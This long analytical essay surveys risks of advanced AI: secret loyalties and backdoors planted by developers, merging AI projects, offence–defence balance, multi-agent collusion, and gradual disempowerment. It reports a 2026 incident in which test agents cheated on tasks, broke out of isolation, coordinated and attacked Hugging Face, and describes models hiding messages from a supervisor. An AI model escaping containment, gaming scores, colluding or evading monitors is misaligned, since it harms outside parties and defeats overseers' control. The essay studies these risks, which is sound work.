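The heads of an AI project could also build in a secret loyalty, so that a system that appears to serve its users actually serves its makers. Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots that pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. *AI Integrity* (2026) suggests that executives may face unprecedented temptation to build in such loyalty when AI suddenly becomes much more capable, for example through recursive self-improvement. An executive could then use loyal agents to shape policy and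 public opinion. The paper also warns that organisations already blur the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. For instance, a company could instruct its model to speak well of the chief executive's political allies and call this an editorial policy.

Secret loyalties are hard to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first experiments on models deliberately trained to have them. The researchers trained models at three scales and tried a range of black-box audits, which examine how a model behaves without looking inside it. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model secretly served, but still caught few of the loyalties. Checking the training data, by contrast, reliably identified the examples that had planted the loyalty. Outside auditors can use this method only if the developer shows them all the data, and a developer who had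 planted a loyalty would have a strong reason to withhold it.

Exclusive access is the third route. Senior people in an AI project or government might be the only ones with superhuman AI help in designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computer systems. They could use this advantage to gather enough power to stage a coup. The AI would not need to be secretly loyal to them, because nobody else would have a comparable system.

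A company that wanted to seize power would still need force, and AI companies do not have armies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that they could capture an automated army through a backdoor, instructions inserted by an insider, or a cyberattack. A successful cyberattack can give the attacker control of an enemy's drones, which a missile can only destroy. A group outside government might also build an automated army from scratch. All these scenarios require machines to do most of the fighting. While armies still depend on human soldiers, those soldiers may refuse to carry out a coup, as they did when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in 1991.

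### One Western project or several

The number of leading projects is partly a political choice, since a government could merge them or close all but one. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current course. That October, Ackerman (2026) wrote in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI was a weapon of mass destruction that the public could not leave to oligarchs.

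The United States has so far kept its AI companies separate. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in October under the director of national intelligence. Leading companies have promised in a voluntary accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They want an independent committee to start reviewing their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

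Rising costs may not force the companies to merge. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and each still cover its training costs. The paper is a rough research note comparing one Western project with several. It is more sceptical of merging than Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, which is mainly about how to design a joint project.

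**Racing between companies.** Competing companies have a reason to neglect safety. Zuckerberg writes in Meta's essay that laboratories copy each other's innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable. A laboratory that spends two extra months testing could lose its whole lead. A single project would face much less of this pressure, but Forethought thinks the benefit could be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race each other, and the government could instead reduce racing by regulating several companies.

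Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reasons to look for faults in their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. The last incentive is weakest for some of the worst dangers, because customers notice when an agent deletes their email but can't see whether it has a secret loyalty.

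**Racing with China.** A country with a long lead has time to stop and test its systems, so speeding up American development could make the race less dangerous. Merging American companies might speed it up by pooling their chips. For example, an American company might be 24 months from AGI and a Chinese one 31 months, a lead of seven months. If a merged American project needed only 20 months, it would lead by 11. But China might merge its own projects and save five months, reducing the American lead to six. If bureaucracy and a shortage of new ideas then delayed the American project by three months, its lead would shrink to three months, compared with seven before the mergers.

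A merger might also provoke China into slowing the United States down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Even a longer lead might not make anyone more careful, because leaders who had merged the companies to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop and test a system when it mattered most. Forethought is therefore unsure whether a merger would make the race with China more or less intense, but its best guess is that the race would become more intense.

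One reader of the comparison thought the main benefit of merging would be slower progress. The reader argued that nuclear fusion research advanced quickly in the 1960s, when many groups were working on it, and became very slow after most of the money went to one approach. Another reader replied that fusion may have become centralised because it was so difficult. A slower American project would allow more time for safety research only if China did not use that time to overtake it.

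A merger's effect on power is clearer. The project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and fewer outside experts could expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, it would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would work more closely with the government too, because a president can pay close attention to one project but not to ten companies. The project and the government would therefore become less independent of each other.

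Forethought considers ways to limit the power of a single project. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could stop the project from making money, lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. These rules would spread power less reliably than competition between developers does. A company that keeps its best model from customers risks losing those customers to a rival, but a single project could break a promise to share its models without losing anything, and might be too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise.

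A group that was far ahead in AI for even a few years could use that time to make its power permanent. One reader argued that people outside the project could wait a few years for better AI, because most capabilities spread anyway. This is a fair point about convenience, but it doesn't address the risk of permanent power.

**Theft.** A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could spend more on each. It would also get the government's best protection. But it would be a more attractive target, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than all the separate companies would have had.

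The better security from a merger would probably stop many criminals and small states, but it would be less effective against China, which has great resources and would want the leading American model even more if there were only one. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing it.

A reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose each of five projects has a 4 per cent chance per year of having its model stolen. The chance of at least one theft is then about 18 per cent, so a single project would be safer even if its risk were four times as high, at 16 per cent. If one of the five has poor security and a 20 per cent risk, the chance of at least one theft rises to 32 per cent. Every project also adds employees who could leak secrets or spy.

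This objection is strong if all the models are about equally good. If the least secure project is also well behind, anyone who steals its model gets a weaker one. The government could also protect several projects at once. In November 2026, the US Justice Department announced a task force to keep foreign states and criminals from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It is too early to tell how well the task force will work.

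### How the risks compare

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging projects into one would do more harm than good, because the additional power would be so dangerous and the benefits look uncertain. It calls this a guess and says nobody should feel very confident that merging would be good. It also expects how well a project is designed to matter more than whether there is one project or several.

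Some readers thought that takeover or the spread of dangerous technology could easily matter more than concentrated power. Forethought accepts that this is possible and has not calculated how the risks balance. Suppose merging would prevent a quarter of takeovers but add three percentage points to the chance of a seizure of power. Merging would then add more risk than it removes if the chance of a takeover is 4 per cent, because it would remove only one point, but it would reduce risk overall if that chance is 20 per cent, because it would remove five.

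People can agree on everything a merger would do and still disagree about whether to have one. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many others do, and doubts that a merger would make takeover much less likely. Anyone who rejects both judgements has good reason to reject its conclusion too.

### Whether one system could be good to everyone

Forethought thinks a single project could go well if people designed it carefully. But if Zuckerberg's value-ranking argument in Meta's essay is right, no design could make a single superintelligence benevolent to everyone.

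He is right that somebody has to lose some disputes. If half a town wants to build on a meadow and the other half wants to keep it, no decision will please everyone. But benevolence does not require giving everyone what they want. A judge who decides which parent a child should live with can care about both parents and still disappoint one.

Zuckerberg's objection also applies to laws, markets and parliaments, which all put some people's values ahead of others'. It also applies to his own plan, because Meta would set the safety limits on its agents and richer users could buy more computing power. Spreading superintelligence widely changes how society settles conflicts between values but doesn't remove those conflicts.

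Another reply is that one system could enforce a few rules, such as bans on murder and engineered viruses, and leave people free to live as they liked. It would not have to settle most of these disputes. A monastery and a nightclub can exist in the same city, even though the people in them have very different values. A singleton in Bostrom's sense could work this way.

Even a short list of rules would require ranking some values. The system would have to decide whether parents may keep their children out of school, whether killing an animal counts as murder, and who originally owned the land. Liberal democracies have to answer such questions too, and most people do not conclude that a democracy cannot be benevolent, so the reply defeats Zuckerberg's argument as he states it.

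People would not necessarily be safe under a system strong enough to enforce its rules on everyone, because it may also be strong enough to change those rules. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can interfere whenever he likes. Citizens of a democracy can vote, go to court or hope that officials will refuse an unjust order. If a superintelligence had replaced those officials and could ignore the courts, its subjects would depend on its goodwill.

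Zuckerberg makes a better argument when he warns about a self-improving system that no other system can check. This danger would exist even if everybody had the same values, because the system might not share them. He wants several laboratories to check one another and to coordinate their response if a self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour. But he also writes that any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. Each laboratory would then have a reason to keep going while the others stopped, so this balance of power would probably need some authority that could make them all stop.

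## Risks when capability is spread among many actors and agents

Distributing advanced AI widely makes it harder for one group to seize power, but it also gives the technology to people who want to do harm. Zuckerberg responds in Meta's August essay that their victims will have it too. How much this helps depends on the kind of attack.

In his courtroom example, the other side's lawyer can answer an argument before the judge decides. He also argues that one person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had one, every system would become more secure. However, an attacker does not wait for the defender to reply, and may need only one weakness that the defender has missed. Equal access protects people only if better AI helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers.

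### How the offence–defence balance shifts

The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask how it changes when both sides invest more. In one of their examples, a wall along half of a country's border does little good because invaders can go round it, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. In 1940, Germany invaded France by going round the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. They think it plausible that France would have defended itself notably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

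They find a similar pattern in a simple model of software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each search for them at random. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the attacker will have, on average, *A* × (100 − *D*)/100 usable flaws.

| Flaws that each side finds, out of 100 | Flaws the attacker can use |
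|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few of a system's flaws, they seldom find the same ones, so giving both sides better tools helps the attacker. Better tools help the defender only once each side finds more than half of the flaws. On this model, giving everyone the same cybersecurity AI could make the world less safe for a while, even if Zuckerberg is right about the long run.

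The extra computing power that Zuckerberg expects defenders to have would reduce this danger but not remove it. In the model, a defender who finds flaws twice as fast as the attacker still leaves about 12 usable flaws at the worst point, half as many as when both find flaws at the same rate.

Defenders may also benefit if both sides use the same AI. The two sides would then tend to find the same flaws, leaving few that only the attacker knows about.

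The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers write new code every day, and AI lets them write it faster. Defenders win in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also assumes that defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it. A phone maker can send a repair to a billion phones within days, but a hospital may still rely on an old scanner whose maker has gone out of business. Zuckerberg wants individuals to have cybersecurity tools partly so that somebody will secure these neglected systems. He also expects superintelligence to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Attackers would still be able to exploit old devices like the scanner and trick people into giving away passwords.

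### When one attack is enough

Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern requires that defenders can hold any weak point they fully cover and, with enough investment, can cover every weak point. They doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, think that defence against drone swarms may meet them, and leave pathogen attacks to future work.

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from everyday materials. Real bombs need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but physicists could not have been sure of this before they did the research.

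Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, police cannot reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can make all countries act together, and a few people would like to cause mass destruction. Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

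If a million people could each make such a weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one would use it that year is about 63 per cent. If 100 million people could make it, somebody would almost certainly use it. A balance of power among them would not help much, because the others could not undo the explosion. Bostrom thought the world might need far more intensive surveillance and a much stronger global authority to survive a black ball of this kind. Both would bring back the dangers of concentrated power.

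Many people fear that AI will help somebody make a biological weapon. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) imagines a typical exchange in which someone answers this fear by saying he can just ask his own AI to make a vaccine. The problem with this reply is that a vaccine takes time to reach people, even if it is designed quickly. Moderna designed its covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming available in January 2020, but Western regulators did not authorise any vaccine until December. Better AI could have shortened the design by a few days at most. Most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing, and then people still had to be willing to take the vaccine.

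A vaccine takes much longer than a software repair, and knowing about a virus does not make anyone immune to it. The air filters and rapid tests in Buterin's imagined pandemic come closer to meeting Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions. A filter works against unknown viruses and can be installed before an outbreak.

Zuckerberg also treats biology differently from software. He wants governments to approve new treatments faster and to restrict the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than restricting knowledge. Restricting materials has the advantage of not requiring centralised AI. He adds that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious trouble with them, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

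Waiting for misuse to appear before responding is reasonable for fraud, where the first few cases do limited damage, but the first successful attack with a contagious virus could kill millions. Such attacks may have been rare so far as much because people lacked the skill as because they lacked the motive. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed to make effective biological weapons, then killed people on the Tokyo underground with nerve gas. If an AI supplied the missing skill, the past record would be a poor guide to future risk.

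Tabarrok is more optimistic because he thinks technology has rarely shifted the offence–defence balance. Part of his evidence is a graph of death rates in conflict, which shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For example, nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city, but they have added almost nothing to the death rate because the fear of retaliation has kept countries from using them since 1945.

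### Failures between agents

Large numbers of personal agents can cause harm even if nobody intends it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, although each was following the rules it had learned. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except where they have only a split second to react.

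Hammond and colleagues define conflict as a failure by agents with different goals to reach an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also much smaller problems. For example, an agent could reserve a table at every restaurant in town and let its user choose later. If everyone's agent did this, the restaurants would be fully booked while most of their tables stood empty.

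Piatti and colleagues tested this kind of problem by giving groups of AI agents a shared resource, such as a lake to fish in or a pasture to graze. The agents had to limit how much they took so that the resource would last. Of the 15 language models tested, even the best kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. When one agent in such a situation takes too much, others often respond by taking more.

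These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may cooperate better. But Hammond and colleagues warn that greater ability could also make conflict worse by helping agents pursue selfish aims. Aligning each agent with its user would not solve the problem if users want different things. This is a gap in Zuckerberg's argument that agents aligned with individuals will keep one another in check.

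Collusion is cooperation between AI systems that ought to be competing or checking one another. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted algorithms that adjusted prices in response to competitors and other data. Hammond and colleagues cite research finding that the stations' profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent across markets with any competition. They think this strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to collude. The owners did not have to plan the collusion, since an algorithm can learn by trial and error that undercutting a rival doesn't pay.

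Agents built on the same model may find it easier to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. An agent playing against a copy of itself might cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. This reasoning could help agents preserve a shared resource such as a lake, but it could also help them collude against their human supervisors.

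### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

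According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents, without being told to, ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and then took control of a group of computers that OpenAI used for research.

Many of the agents had test tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Most had already found the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed the scoring system would check how they had found them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, but the attack did not improve their scores.

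METR says the agents could do things as a group that none of them could have done alone, partly because some were willing to fail their own tasks to get information for the rest. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, handed out about a tenth of all assignments. This is an example of what Tomašev and colleagues mean by a group with abilities that its members lack, although no developer or market organised this one.

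Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems, which it linked to Hugging Face on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and the internet as early as late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not know how significant this activity was.

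OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads agents' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that the system's current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. When it published its account on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

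METR's numbers are approximate. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted.

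All of the agents came from OpenAI, and most of the activity came from a single unreleased model. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names. The incident is therefore better evidence about what can happen when one company runs many copies than about a world in which many people own different AI systems. The agents had similar training, similar tasks and the same reason to cheat, which made it easier to cooperate. They also influenced one another. One agent recognised that it should not attack an outside company, but went ahead after another told it to. Agents from competing developers might have cooperated less readily, but we cannot tell from this incident.

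The break-in does give Zuckerberg's argument some support, because a separate company discovered it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. He points out that Hugging Face repaired its systems with widely available open models, but those models helped only after the agents had got in.

### A thousand owners with one model

Spreading AI among many owners does not protect them from a shared fault if they all use the same model. Suppose a thousand firms each run their own copy of an open-weight model to check invoices for fraud. The firms are independent in that nobody can order them all to change their policies, but a criminal who finds a fake invoice that fools one copy can send it to all of them. The developer can publish a better version, but it cannot repair the firms' copies, so each firm has to install the new version.

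The same problem weakens systems in which several AI models check one another. Suppose ten models each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten miss a given fault is 0.1 to the power of ten, or one in ten billion. If they are copies that miss exactly the same faults, the other nine checks add nothing and the chance is still one in ten.

Most groups of checkers would fall in between. If all ten models share a blind spot covering just 1 per cent of faults and their other mistakes are unrelated, the group would miss about 1 per cent of faults, about the same as two fully independent checkers. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would barely help, while adding one without it would catch most of the remaining faults.

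Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection for markets in which AI agents trade, and they expect these to be strong enough if the layers mostly fail independently. The layers may not fail independently if one model runs both the agents and the programs that monitor them. Tomašev and colleagues also note that agents based on the same model are less likely to have conflicting aims. An owner may therefore have to accept more risk of shared faults to reduce the risk of conflict, or the reverse.

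Training a model is expensive, but a developer can spread the cost over millions of copies, which is a reason to expect many copies of a few models. Buying from several developers helps, but probably less than buyers might expect from the number of brands, since most leading models share a basic design and learn from much of the same public text. Still, combining models from different companies helped in Wu and colleagues' medical study.

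### When rivals can expose one another

Drexler argued in 2019 that collusion between AI systems is fragile, because a single system that refuses to take part can expose the others. Suppose ten systems are checking a dangerous plan, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that all ten stay silent is about 11 per cent if they decide independently, but 80 per cent if they are copies that always make the same decision.

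Drexler thought developers could make collusion harder by using systems with different designs, training and information, and by limiting their chances to build cooperation over time. German petrol stations are close to the opposite case, because a few sellers face the same rivals every day and can see each other's prices. Their algorithms therefore have many chances to learn that high prices benefit all the sellers. A model that reviews one piece of work by an unfamiliar system has no such history.

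A supervisor built on a different developer's model may be less likely to collude with the agents it supervises, but it may also be worse at noticing when they collude with each other. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text and got them past an equally capable supervisor 26 per cent of the time. Hiding messages became easier when the sender and receiver shared knowledge that the supervisor lacked.

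A system that refuses to take part in misconduct also needs someone to report it to. Some of OpenAI's agents declined to join the attack on Hugging Face, and one called it "clearly unethical". But none of the refusals OpenAI describes included a warning to a person, and the attack continued. If the agents had been able to report misconduct easily and staff had been watching for reports, even one objection might have been enough to stop the attack.

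Rival companies have a commercial reason to expose each other's faults, but only if they can detect them. OpenAI's agents first used the company's systems to pass messages on 12 May, two months before any of them attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders were unlikely to notice as long as the agents stayed inside the company. Outside inspectors could help, especially since developers racing for a lead of a few months may be reluctant to look for reasons to stop.

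Even a rival as capable as the dangerous system can help only if someone can still limit the damage. A company that learns of a break-in can often repair its software within days. If someone releases an engineered virus, a company may be able to help develop a vaccine, but the virus will keep spreading in the meantime.

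## Risks when institutions come to run on AI

People could lose control of their institutions without a rebellion or a break-in like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which had a victim, a date and a security team that could respond. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes, consent and attention. Institutions that can run on AI have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them. The researchers think this step-by-step loss of influence, which they call gradual disempowerment, could happen even if each AI system does what its designers intend, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

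### What institutions need from people

**The economy.** Most adults without large savings depend on wages, their own or someone else's. Employers pay those wages because they need the work, and households then influence what companies make by choosing what to buy. If AI does the work more cheaply, people who own shares may get richer, but people who have only their labour to sell lose their income, their influence as customers and their ability to strike.

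**The state.** Governments need wage earners to pay taxes, and officials and soldiers to carry out orders. A small group could use AI to seize power, but a government can also stop depending on its citizens without anyone planning it. Suppose a country earns $60 billion a year in wages, which it taxes at 30 per cent, and $40 billion in profits, which it taxes at 15 per cent. Wages bring in $18 billion of its $24 billion in revenue. AI then doubles the country's income to $200 billion but cuts wages to $10 billion. At the same tax rates, the government collects $31.5 billion, but only $3 billion of that comes from wages.

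The government now has nearly a third more money, but the share that comes from wages has fallen from 75 to about 10 per cent. It could spend the extra money on people who have lost their jobs. But a general strike would hardly affect its revenue, so those people depend more on its goodwill, like the citizens of the oil-funded states that Drago and Laine describe.

**Culture.** Cultures have had to keep enough of their members healthy and productive to survive. If a movement persuaded everyone to stop farming, its followers would starve. Once AI does the productive work, a culture can spread even if it makes people helpless or miserable, because this no longer harms the economy. AI could also produce most of the news, songs and arguments that people encounter, and be the friend they discuss them with. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes that criticise much of the *Gradual Disempowerment*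 paper, accepts that removing this limit on culture makes cultural change more dangerous.

These losses can reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff with AI benefits from laws and attitudes that favour replacement, and it can spend its growing profits on lobbying and persuasion. A government that relies on taxing those profits has a reason to pass such laws. People who lose their jobs may then ask for help from a state that no longer needs their taxes, and try to win over voters who get their news from AI.

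*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's authors, compares this problem to the pea in a shell game, because experts move it to parts of society they know less well. An economist may assume that the state will share out the income, while a political scientist may assume that the economy will keep workers powerful enough to make the state do so. The post's author guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously.

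Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction. People need a lot of land, energy and food to live well, and they might no longer be able to stop institutions from using these resources for something else.

### Two earlier stories

The idea draws on two older accounts of how AI could go wrong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano expected machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe because much of what they want is hard to measure. He rejected the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly defeats everyone. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* summarises how the slow catastrophe would happen. Developers train AI systems on easily measured goals, such as positive feedback from the operator, and organisations use them for policing, manufacturing and running companies. At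 first the results look great, and most people are much richer than they are today.

For example, the head of a benefits agency might tell an AI to reduce complaints. The AI could do this by making fairer decisions or by making the complaints form harder to find. A more capable AI would be better at both, and the agency's figures would look equally good. In Christiano's story, an institution can stop serving people in this way while its records show steady improvement. In the second half of his essay, training produces AI systems that seek influence for themselves and may eventually take control suddenly.

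The other account, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), is a story about competition. Critch imagines software that helps managers run companies. The software works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. Within a few years, they replace nearly all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

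Critch calls these companies the "production web". They sell people plenty of cheap goods, but their real objectives are encoded in networks of parameters that nobody can interpret. Eventually the companies no longer need to please people. They use up or destroy things people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate to keep up. Each version ends the same way, because competition favours whoever automates next. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Similarly, correcting one company's AI would make little difference if a competitor took its place. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same pressure in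 governments and culture as well as in markets.

### Harm without a culprit

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. This makes the loss hard to notice or to blame on anyone.

A minister might order the benefits agency to shorten waiting times, so the director buys an AI system. The supplier trains it on past decisions and treats any decision that nobody appealed as correct, so the system learns to refuse people who are unlikely to appeal. Caseworkers have only a few minutes per claim and approve most of its recommendations, and an auditor confirms that a person signed each one. Ten years later, most of the money goes to people who are good at appealing, although nobody chose this policy.

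Everyone involved can give a sensible reason for what they did and name someone else who had more control. Each step also looked useful because waiting times fell. The minister still has the legal power to change the policy, but she relies on AI to assess its effects, work out how to rewrite it and predict the results of doing so.

The law may not help, because courts usually need to identify a harm and who caused it. Critch points out that American competition law judges companies largely by whether consumers benefit, and the production web's customers get cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, their lives depend on the companies' factories. In the version with automated banks, governments cannot shut the companies down without a civil war.

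Politicians also tend to respond to visible crises before slow changes in how institutions work. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in post-AGI governance*, argues that this tendency is one of the ways people lose their part in decisions, and not just poor attention management. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until it collapses. People would easily notice the collapse, but by then it would probably be too late to reverse.

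### Signs of lost influence

People could check for the loss by asking what would still change if they acted differently. Each of the signs below also has an innocent explanation.

| What to measure | Worrying result | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of public revenue that comes from wages | It falls for years while total revenue rises | Voters have chosen to tax profits and still control how the government spends the money |
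| AI decisions that officials reverse | Officials reverse fewer, and also miss more errors that testers have planted | The planted errors have become harder to spot |
| Sales between highly automated companies | They grow much faster than sales to households | Companies are building factories that will serve households later |
| Effects of a strike | Services and profits hardly change | The service has good emergency cover |
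| Effects of an election | The government changes, but the AI's instructions and decisions do not | Both parties wanted the same policy |
| A week without the AI | Staff can no longer do the essential work | The work was never possible without computers |

The share of government revenue that comes from taxing wages is the easiest sign to track, because governments already publish most of the figures. But it shows only whether the state needs workers' money, and pensioners and students have political influence without paying much tax on wages. The strike and election tests measure that influence more directly, though a country may have to wait years for a clear result. If several signs worsened together over several years, an innocent explanation would be much harder to believe.

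A single measurement also means little without an earlier one for comparison. Even today, a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy cannot simply order a company to switch off a data centre, because the law protects its owner. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that institutions still serve people well enough to correct themselves. If people already struggle to agree on basic facts, they may be unable to recognise the problem or act together against it.

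### Whether aligned assistants would warn people

If everyone had a truthful and very capable assistant, they could ask it whether they were losing control and what to do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this argument to the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies. They would know what was coming, have strong reasons to prevent it, and be few enough to reach an agreement. A commenter in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* thinks the problem would be solved by corrigible AI, by which they mean AI that lets people correct it and does not undermine their ability to do so.

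Kulveit and colleagues doubt that most AI will be aligned with individuals. Companies and governments build and run most of it, and these institutions may serve people less well than they seem to. One co-author imagines a government that uses a slightly superhuman AI. Officials disagree about whether it should care about world peace or put their own country first, so its instructions are muddled. Factions keep rewriting them, and the AI ends up strengthening whichever group wins. Another co-author adds that an assistant might tell its user that only major political reform would help, then refuse to work towards that reform because its government overseers would object.

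People may also ask for the wrong kind of help. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, American rules stopped many laboratories from testing for the virus. One reader of the paper imagines half the officials involved asking an AI how to allow testing, and the other half asking how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment. Testing might still have been illegal even if each AI had served its user perfectly.

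A warning is most useful to someone who can act on it alone. A company that learns that its industry is leaving people behind still loses customers if it alone slows down. One of the paper's authors accepts that capable assistants might make agreements easy enough to reach to avoid this problem, but expects coordination to remain hard because companies, countries and factions all compete at once. The critics expect coordination to be easier because the leading companies and countries are few and will deal with each other repeatedly. Neither side has good evidence about how much AI would help.

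### Whether owners and voters stay in control

People as a group could lose their wages to AI and still keep their wealth. If AI systems cannot own property, all the income they produce goes to the people who own the companies, machines and land. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that even if AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. People would still control most spending, including on culture, though a small minority might have nearly all the money.

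Christiano raised a similar objection to Critch's story. An automated company aligned with its shareholders can trade in the production web and be just as efficient as the others. Christiano asked at what point it would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests.

Some of the paper's authors answer that owners and leaders have less control than their titles suggest. A chief executive or prime minister gets power and status from an institution, but in return has to do much of what keeps it going. One critic replies that shareholders receive profits even though they know little about what their companies do. In the most detailed response to this critic, one author expects AI systems to gain rights, which could let them keep what they earn. Another participant suggests that AI systems would not need rights, because they could manage property whose legal owners had stopped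 paying attention.

The disagreement depends largely on whether keeping people in control reduces a group's resources once or slows its growth every year. One of the paper's authors compares a group that hands everything to AI with a group that keeps people in control. Suppose the two groups start with equal resources, and the second group loses a tenth of its resources once by keeping people in control. If both then grow at the same rate, the second group keeps about 47 per cent of the total indefinitely. If it instead grows by 20 per cent a year while the first grows by 30 per cent, its share falls to about 8 per cent after 30 years.

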